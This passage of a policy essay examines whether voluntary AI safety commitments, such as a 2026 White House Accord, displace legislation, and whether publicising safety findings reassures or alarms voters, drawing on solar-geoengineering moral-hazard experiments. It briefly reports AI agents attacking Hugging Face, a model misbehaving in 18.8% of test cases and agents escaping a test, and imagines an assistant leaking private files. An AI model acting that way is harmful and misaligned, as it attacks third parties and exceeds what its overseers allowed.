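These are sensible things to ask for, but the commitments are weakly worded. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was written by a former employee of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It says that agreements there must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The companies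 used "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards and best practices.

The Accord has no penalties and is less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". Even the promised meetings carry some antitrust risk for the companies. Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A law could require every developer to slow down without exposing any of them to such a suit, so some useful kinds of restraint may be easier to achieve through legislation than through voluntary commitments.

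On future laws, the signatories agreed only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Congress could read this as an invitation to use the Accord as a template, but also as a sign that there is no hurry. The people involved also saw the Accord differently. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

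The Accord also borrowed from the FRONTIER Act, a bill with provisions on outside audits and companies' handling of risks that members of the House had introduced two months earlier. The companies were promising a voluntary version of something Congress was already considering. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, a company would do this if it thought a law was getting close, but a company that agreed with the bill would do the same.

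### The bill that failed the same day

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory reviews. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

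Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also said that federal standards had to address the growing number of different state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States was competing with China. Cruz said he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

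None of these objections relies on the companies' promises. The impasse also began before the Accord was signed, so the Accord can't have caused it. Several hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill, and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties. Two weeks earlier, the Republican Rand Paul had blocked a bill from John Kennedy, another Republican, that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that the requirement would cover search engines and medical software.

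Critics have better evidence from the House. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any bill. According to Roll Call, he instead promoted the industry's statement of principles, with its "robust internal controls" and layers of review. He came close to directly using a promise in place of a law, and as Speaker he has great power over which bills reach a vote.

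But Johnson had already taken this position. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he said on television on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The Accord gave him a better way to defend a decision he had probably already made. It could still have done harm if it made that decision easier to defend, or reassured colleagues who might have pressed him to change it.

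Some senators reacted differently. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for the largest stock-market listings in history would put safety above profit. On the same day, the Republican Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis, also a Republican, took the template view and suggested finding out which rules companies thought they could accept, then building a certification scheme, perhaps like the international standards for quality management.

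Warner's own proposals had become stricter over the summer. In July he had introduced a bill that combined testing before release with a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By late September he wanted mandatory reporting with deadlines. Between the two bills, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which may explain the change. The companies' promises during the same weeks evidently hadn't satisfied him.

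### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) noted that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law. On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

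Unlike the Accord, the bill includes penalties. According to WLRN, a new official in the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

Its most disputed clause is Section 9(b), which, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to publishing risk information, outside audits and reporting incidents. California, New York and Illinois had been the most active states in those areas.

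If Congress adopted only the duties that companies have already accepted voluntarily and barred states from requiring more, those commitments would become legally binding, but no state could strengthen them. Under "floor preemption", by contrast, a state could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that uses floor preemption, but not yet its full text.

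Earlier attempts to override the states relied on presidential power or on lighter rules:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025.** Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
- **March 2026.** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
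- **July 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

These efforts threatened binding state laws more directly than any company's promise did. They also suggest the industry did not expect promises to stop states from legislating. The CCIA, an industry trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster economic growth. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it.

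At a debate on 1 December, the CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules cost small companies the most. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't, and that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In 2026 Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to bring it back.

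The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for requiring developers to adopt a framework for their most advanced models.

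Trump remains in office and could veto any bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the Democrats voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Lobbying, China and party politics

The companies made the same promises to everybody, yet California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws while Congress did not. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the promises explain Congress's inaction. Something more specific to Washington must have stopped Congress, though the promises could still have softened the laws everywhere.

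Party politics is a more likely explanation for the lack of a binding law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new AI law. Republicans interviewed for Reuters' *I'm not a doomer* preferred to let private companies compete, or said they believed in limited government. According to IAPP, Cruz had earlier objected even to official guidance on best practice, which he called "something out of Orwell", so he is unlikely to be relying on voluntary restraint as a substitute for law.

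Each party was also divided over other issues that became tied to AI safety. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) listed disputes among Republicans about children's online safety, copyright and data centres, and noted that Democrats had divisions of their own. Semafor attributed the failure of the 2025 attempt to override state laws to Republican opposition. A safety bill tied to any of these disputes could fail even if nobody trusted the companies.

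Rivalry with China gives opponents a reason to reject a law even when they accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that restrictions at home would put China ahead. Warner replied that the United States should work with China and other countries on safety, which would reduce the disadvantage of regulating alone.

Lobbying is harder to separate from promises, since companies use promises when they lobby. By September 2026 some of the companies were also asking for laws. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as meeting political resistance in Washington. Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In this case politicians resisted the companies' appeals more than the companies resisted the politicians' proposals, the opposite of what the displacement view predicts.

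A company that asks for a law can still be choosing a mild one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important duties depended on methods nobody had yet developed, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits. A company could support such a law knowing that much of it would have no effect for years.

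### What would count as evidence of displacement

When a politician who has opposed regulation for years cites a voluntary commitment, that is weak evidence that the commitment took the place of a law. It would be much stronger evidence if someone who had supported a bill withdrew that support because of a commitment. Researchers could compare the sponsors of AI bills before and after the 2023 commitments, the Seoul summit and the Accord, and interview those who changed sides. Letters from companies to legislators would also help, particularly any that offered a voluntary measure in exchange for dropping a bill.

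An experiment like the one by Malhotra and colleagues could test officials' reactions. Researchers would ask several hundred state legislators whether they support compulsory reviews of new models. A random third would first read the Accord, another third would read the Accord and a note that it has no penalties, and the rest would read neither. If support were 70% among those who read neither and 55% among those who read only the Accord, reading it would have lowered support by 15 points. If support were close to 70% among those who also read the note, legislators had been mistaking the Accord for something enforceable, and better information might solve much of the problem.

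The FRONTIER Act offers another test, because it would make some of the Accord's steps compulsory. If the companies that signed the Accord support the bill, their promises will have served as a template for law. If they lobby against audits that they have said every company should have, and members of Congress cite the Accord when voting no, critics will have direct evidence, so far missing, that the promises took the place of law.

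## Do published safety findings reassure people or alarm them?

Safety research could delay regulation by making the public less worried about AI, because politicians find it easier to put off a bill when voters aren't angry. But a company that publishes a safety test also tells people about dangers they may never have heard of, so publishing could instead alarm them and increase pressure for regulation.

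### Finding a danger, fixing it and adding safeguards

Suppose a developer announces that its AI assistant emailed private files to strangers in four of every 100 trials. It adds that new training has cut this to one in 100, and that a person will now check every email before it goes out. Each part of the announcement could affect people differently. The leaks are alarming, the training suggests that the company can fix its faults, and the checks should limit the damage even if the training fails.

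Now suppose that 60% of people who have heard nothing want a strict AI law, compared with 70% of those who hear only about the leak and 63% of those who hear about both the leak and the fix. News of the fix lowers support for the law by seven points, which is what critics of safety research fear. But if nobody would have known about the leak without the company's tests, the research has raised support by three points overall. If a journalist would have exposed the leak anyway, the research has lowered support by seven points. The effect on support therefore depends on what people would have heard without the research, as well as on how they react to it.

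### An experiment on safeguards

The closest experiment concerns AI systems that might have feelings. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, such as the ability to feel pain. A random third of participants learned nothing more. Another third read that the company had no safeguards to reduce the chance of the AI suffering, and the rest read that it did have such safeguards. Everyone then said how strongly they supported or opposed the project.

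The survey took place in May 2024. The table shows the share of each group who supported the project somewhat or strongly.

| Participants | No information | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public (768 people) | 42% | 21% | 48% |
| AI researchers (525 people) | 54% | 22% | 56% |

On a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, learning that there were no safeguards lowered the average answer by about 0.9 points. Learning that there were safeguards made no significant difference compared with learning nothing. Among the public alone, the average was 0.21 points higher, but given the sample sizes, the true effect could be between zero and nearly half a point.

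People who received no information may have assumed that a company would have safeguards. Mentioning safeguards may also remind people why a project needs them. Among the researchers, 15% of those told about safeguards strongly supported the project, compared with 22% of those who received no information, although the gap could be chance.

If the same pattern held for ordinary AI safety, announcing safeguards would win a company little support from people who had never thought about the danger, but would win back about one point from people who had learned that the company had no safeguards. Safety research would then mainly remove opposition, much as Wei Dai thinks it removes a leader's reason to wait.

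The experiment is weak evidence of how people react to safety findings. Its safeguards protected the AI from suffering, and people may react differently to safeguards that protect themselves. Participants also judged an imaginary project, not a law or a product. Only 6% of the invited researchers ended up in the sample, and the paper is inconsistent about whether members of the public answered the experimental questions, since its methods section says they skipped them.

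Other answers in the survey suggest that people don't see company safeguards as a substitute for law. Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should start adding safeguards now, and 66% agreed that governments should already regulate AI systems with subjective experience. If both figures are right, at least half of the public agreed with both.

### Headlines and warning labels

Some critics complain that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none.

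The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

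People seem able to worry about two dangers at once, so publicising one AI problem doesn't necessarily make voters forget the others. But the headlines in the experiments described what AI in general might do, while a safety finding concerns a particular model. Participants also never read that a company had fixed a problem. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but the main article reports only how they rated the risks and benefits.

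The result also does not show how alarm affects institutions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, individuals may keep worrying about present harms while officials and funders shift their attention to other issues.

Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenarios described. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages describe harms closer to people's own lives, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and communications groups that want more public involvement, so an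 independent replication would be valuable.

Critics of safety research may have some reason to worry. Nielsen expects companies to fix the faults that customers notice, and those fixes could calm the public more than any others, even if they do nothing about more distant dangers.

Warning labels are closer to a company disclosing a fault in its own product. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. The 2,610 participants were randomly assigned a version with no label or with one of three increasingly severe labels. The mildest label, which only disclosed that the system was AI, made no measurable difference. The two stronger labels warned about the sycophancy or its effects and lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard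 deviations. This effect is small. The average person who saw one of these warnings trusted the chatbot's morals less than about 57% of people who saw no label did.

People who saw the stronger warnings also said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again, but the labels did little to stop its advice from influencing them.

Studies disagree on whether trust labels make people trust AI more. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which they did and another in which they did not. The second was by Wischnewski and colleagues, who suggest that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on certificates for automated investment advice, gives a slightly different version of this theory, in which labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness.

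Under both versions, a certificate adds little trust in a system that already seems trustworthy. The versions differ about systems that seem very untrustworthy, which is the more important case after an accident. Under one, an outside auditor's approval could restore much of the lost trust, while under the other it would have little effect.

### Does trust in companies weaken support for regulation?

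Reassurance matters politically only if it makes people want less regulation, and survey results conflict on whether it does. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*).

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI "requires regulation".

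Both results could be true because the questions differ. Someone who trusts airlines may want the government to inspect aircraft but see no reason to ground the planes. Someone can also agree that AI requires regulation while supporting only a very mild law, so the 2023 survey is closer to what critics have in mind.

Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis could also have hidden an effect of trust on support for regulation. They held constant how risky people thought AI was, and people who saw more risk wanted more regulation. If trusting a company makes AI seem less risky, holding perceived risk constant removes part of the effect that critics describe.

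Neither survey shows that trust in AI companies causes people to oppose a ban, because enthusiasm about AI may explain both. The environmental experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz are better evidence of cause and effect, but they weren't about AI.

The German study *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's proposed AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Opinions of existing protections therefore seem to matter, but the question was about a law, not a company's promise.

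Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose proposals with government control only about three points more often than those with self-regulation by companies. Americans preferred government control, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

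This suggests that people care much more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them. A company that convincingly promised to put safety first might satisfy many people who would otherwise prefer government control. But the proposals were hypothetical, and participants had no reason to wonder whether the companies would keep their word.

### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

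In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an alarming safety finding that reached a wide audience. A good test of its effect would compare similar groups' answers to the same question in June and August. The polls from that year asked different questions at different times, so they can't show how much opinion changed.

Support for regulation was already strong before the incidents. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey the previous December, support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The backlash against AI data centres had also begun. In June Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, lost his Republican primary by 43% to 34% after championing a huge AI campus, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Residents feared it would use up scarce water and strain the electricity grid.

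Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults conducted in August, after the breach. Sixty-five per cent opposed building data centres in their own communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, so opposition to data centres is a poor measure of fear about AI safety.

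The exit polls from November's midterm elections have the same weakness. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. The issue ranked last of five, behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%. Because the poll grouped AI with data centers, it doesn't distinguish voters worried about their water bills from voters worried about AI agents escaping from a test.

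CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. CBS asked them five weeks after six companies signed the White House Accord, and years after most of those companies began publishing safety research. The public hadn't relaxed, which counts against the strongest form of the critics' claim. But the findings don't show whether people would have been even more hostile if the companies had published nothing.

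Observers disagreed about how to interpret the vote. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. Other analysts warned that many issues had shaped the result. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, people strongly opposed data centres but were more concerned about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Alex Roark, who runs the American Innovation Policy Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that the real issue was a few people's power over everyone else's lives.

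### Why companies warn about their own products

AI companies warn people as well as reassure them. In May 2023 several of their chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Amodei's essays in 2026 were more detailed and urgent. People have read such warnings as sincere alarm, as advertising, or as a bid for favourable rules.

If a company is sincerely alarmed, it should make sacrifices it could have avoided. Anthropic's delay to its next model and OpenAI's 11-day halt are consistent with this. So is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, since he reportedly gave up valuable shares. Scientists also signed the 2023 statement, and many of them had no product to sell.

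The advertising reading is that a warning about a dangerous model is also a claim that the model is powerful. Anthropic sold shares to the public two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give this reading limited support, because headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one. But a hospital choosing software to manage patient records has little reason to want a model that might attack other organisations. So these warnings may impress investors and governments more than customers, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

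A company that wants favourable rules would ask for duties it already meets, or duties that take effect only after someone invents a new method. OpenAI's proposed federal framework partly fits that description. Amodei's call for embedded evaluators fits it less well, because they would expose his own company to unusual scrutiny.

A chief executive may fear AI and also notice that saying so attracts investors and lawmakers' attention. Whether or not a warning is sincere, it can raise the company's share price or lead to a strict law. Outsiders can learn more from a company's conduct than from guessing at its motives. They can check whether it supports audits and penalties in its private letters to legislators as well as in public, and whether it discloses accidents before a journalist asks.

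### How alarm can fail to slow anything down

Critics and defenders of safety research both tend to assume that a frightened public would restrain AI companies. This would happen only if people acted on their fear in a way that affected dangerous models.

People alarmed by safety findings may only want developers to add safeguards before going ahead. In Dreksler and colleagues' experiment, the lack of safeguards turned people against the project, but nearly half of the public supported it when it had them.

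People can also direct their fear of AI at whatever is nearest. In November, voters approved nearly all of the 41 local measures on data centres, including bans, temporary halts and limits on energy use. None of these measures required a company to test a model or keep it from hacking. Analysts expected some projects to move to other states, and many noted that slower construction in the United States doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand for AI computing.

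Governments may respond to a frightening technology by trying to get it first. Ted Cruz cited competition with China when he blocked a bill for mandatory reviews, and a warning that AI could be a decisive weapon strengthens that argument. Public opinion may not push the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, towards a joint solution. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

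People with more influence may also want less restraint. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but they favoured government control over company control more strongly.

Alarm can still have some effect through elections. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposing data centres was still associated with supporting Democrats after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That gives Democrats a reason to pursue AI regulation in the new Congress, though not necessarily the kind that safety researchers would choose.

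### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read a real safety finding about an AI model, learn that the company has fixed the fault, and then say what the law should require. It wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could use the results of OpenAI's internal test of computer use for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, and assign people at random to one of five groups:

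- **Nothing.** They read an article on another subject.
- **The danger.** They read only that the older model misbehaved in 18.8% of cases.
- **The danger and the fix.** They also read that the newer model's figure was 3.4%.
- **The danger, the fix and the safeguards.** They also read that the company monitors the model and can stop it.
- **The safeguards alone.** They read about the monitoring but not the test.

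Everyone would then say whether they supported releasing the model and whether they wanted a law requiring outside tests. They could also choose how many of their own tasks to hand to an AI assistant, which would show whether reassurance changed their behaviour as well as their opinions. Reliably detecting a five-point difference in support would require about 1,500 people per group, or 7,500 in all. Researchers should ask again some weeks later, because alarm and reassurance may fade at different rates.

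An experiment could have one group read about a model's danger and the fix, a second read only about the danger, and a third read nothing. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether publishing the research reassures the public overall, and comparing it with the second would show how much of the alarm the fix removes. Within each of the first two groups, half could see the company's name on the report and half could see an independent evaluator's, to test whether people discount good news from a company with something to sell.

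## What experiments on solar geoengineering found

For over a decade, researchers have told people about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and tested whether this makes them less willing to cut emissions. Nobody has yet measured in a similar way how news of a safety fix changes what people want from AI law.

The worry that research on solar geoengineering would undermine emissions cuts is older than the experiments. A report to the US president raised the idea of reflecting sunlight in 1965, but for decades scientists mostly avoided studying it. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, gives this worry as one of the main reasons. When the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen called for serious research in 2006, fellow scientists criticised him heavily. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, political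 opposition led Cambridge University scientists to postpone a very simple outdoor test using a water hose attached to a helium balloon.

Clive Hamilton, an Australian ethicist, wrote in the EuTRACE Journal (2013) that geoengineering research was "virtually certain to reduce mitigation incentives". Lin, a law professor, thought the effect likely based on studies of insurance and psychology, but expected direct evidence to be hard to find. Gernot Wagner and Christine Merk also expected fossil-fuel companies to use the technology as an excuse. But they wanted the research to go ahead, and in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* they pointed out that the same objection could have been made against seat belts, health insurance and fire brigades.

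Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, showed a representative British sample a case either for or against the moral hazard argument, and people found the case for it more convincing. Their responses reflect what they believe others will do, which may differ from what they do themselves.

### Experiments in which people did more to cut emissions

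The first experiment to test the worry with real money took place in Germany in spring 2015. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 members of an online panel €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50 kg cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

Before deciding, one group read only about climate change. A second also read about the risks and benefits of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the best-known form of solar geoengineering. A third read extra text about climate change, to show whether any effect came from reading about geoengineering or just from reading more.

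If geoengineering made people complacent, the second group should have bought the fewest offsets. Its members bought 4.59 on average, compared with 4.00 in the first group and 4.22 in the third, but these differences could have been due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes and background, those who had read about geoengineering bought 0.77 more offsets than the first group, a statistically significant difference.

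The adjustment is the weak point because people answered some of the attitude questions after reading the text, which may have changed their answers. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, warn that adjusting for such answers can bias the result. Merk and colleagues also dropped 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for rushing or answering "don't know" to a key question. Their study is good evidence that the text didn't make Germans buy many fewer offsets, and weaker evidence that it made them buy more.

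In the geoengineering group, 42% of people said the text had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets. Merk and colleagues think people were trying to prevent a future in which anyone would need to spray the particles. Those who thought the spraying would work had the best reason to buy fewer offsets, but they bought no fewer than people who hadn't read about it.

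Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax. Those told about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax. The increase came from respondents with egalitarian and communitarian outlooks. Antoan and colleagues criticise this analysis too, because it adjusts for answers people gave after the treatment.

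Both experiments tested individuals, but countries respond to one another. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) therefore had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each round, each player had 100 units of money and could invest some of it in protecting the whole group from a coming disaster. This investment represented cutting emissions.

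In some sessions, after five rounds, players saw how much the group had invested and could then also choose a level of free cooling to limit the remaining damage. The highest level that anyone chose applied to the whole group. Too much or too little cooling was costly, and players preferred different amounts, so one player could impose more than the others wanted.

In the first five rounds, players in both kinds of session invested about 48 units. Over the next ten, those without the cooling option invested 32.6 units on average and those with it invested 41, about a quarter more. Investment usually declines over time in such games, and the cooling option slowed the decline. Groups ended up with about 25% more cooling than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most cooling. Cherry and his coauthors think players invested more to limit the damage from this excess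 cooling, since a group that had cut its emissions needed less cooling.

Unlike surveys, the game accounts for the possibility that a country fears another country's geoengineering more than it welcomes its own. But the rules created that fear by having players want different amounts of cooling. If they had all wanted the same amount, they would have had less reason to invest. The students also couldn't negotiate, had no industry lobbying them, and earned about $21 each for an hour's play.

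### Experiments in which people did less

Raimi, Maki and colleagues found in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019) that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emissions cuts, as critics fear. This happened among conservatives and others alike. A highly optimistic text, which suggested "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change, reduced support the most. According to Antoan and colleagues, a more moderate description did not reduce support.

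Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) summarise the same study differently in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. They report that support fell whichever description people read, though the size and statistical significance of the fall varied. Both summaries could be right if the moderate description lowered support by too little to rule out chance.

Some readers will be less keen on expensive policies after reading a text so optimistic that the problem seems almost solved. The result still matters, because a fossil fuel company could publish such a text. The experiment shows what effective propaganda might do, but it is much weaker evidence of what a scientific report would do.

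Some evidence suggests the type of remedy matters too. *The Hazard of Environmental Morality*, by Wagner and Merk, describes an American survey in which people who had heard about removing carbon dioxide from the air became slightly less willing to support policies to cut emissions. Carbon removal addresses the cause of warming and sounds less alarming than spraying particles into the sky, so it may be easier to see as a real solution. But Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a later study of carbon removal that found no such effect once the comparison group had also read about climate change.

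### Experiments that found little or no change

Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave people from a nationally representative British sample a brief introduction to solar geoengineering. The introduction did not change most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or their trust in climate science. It increased trust in climate science among conservatives who had first answered the question about taxes.

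Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo probably ran the most careful test of behaviour, with 2,284 Americans in March 2022. They advertised it as a study of current topics and had everyone read about abortion and gene editing, so that participants couldn't easily guess its purpose. Each participant was also randomly assigned a third text, on geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. The geoengineering text was neutral and covered both risks and benefits.

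Participants could earn up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then keep the money or give it to one of three charities, one of which worked on climate change. They could also click through to real petitions, including one for climate action. For the survey questions, the researchers paid a bonus for answers that were more common than other participants had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty.

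| Outcome | Racism text | Emissions cuts text | Geoengineering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average gift to it, counting those who gave nothing | 3.16p | 3.32p | 3.40p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

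The geoengineering text had no statistically significant effect on any of the five outcomes. Since that doesn't prove there was no effect, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They ruled out changes of more than five percentage points in the share who gave to the climate charity, six points in clicks, and about 0.2 points on either five-point scale.

Those limits are less reassuring for donations than for opinions. Only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of five percentage points would mean losing a third of the donors. The best estimate was a small rise, but the 95% confidence interval included a fall of nearly three percentage points, or almost a fifth of the donors. Estimated support for the carbon tax was about 0.08 points lower, as critics would expect, but chance could explain the difference.

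*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) used a much larger sample but a much weaker measure. Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements from a big American environmental group, and counted how many "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Some advertisements promoted clean technology as part of "sensible" climate policy, and others promoted geoengineering in the same way. Another set, illustrated with "madmen", described geoengineering as the oil industry's latest excuse.

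In the first of Merk and Wagner's three experiments, 1.88% of the users who saw an advertisement liked the page. In the broadest audience, 1.51% of viewers liked the page when the "sensible policy" advertisement mentioned geoengineering, and 1.68% did when it mentioned clean technology. The geoengineering version did slightly worse under all four messages in that audience, but Merk and Wagner found no significant difference between the versions in any audience. Across all three experiments, they found effects only with extreme messengers or descriptions.

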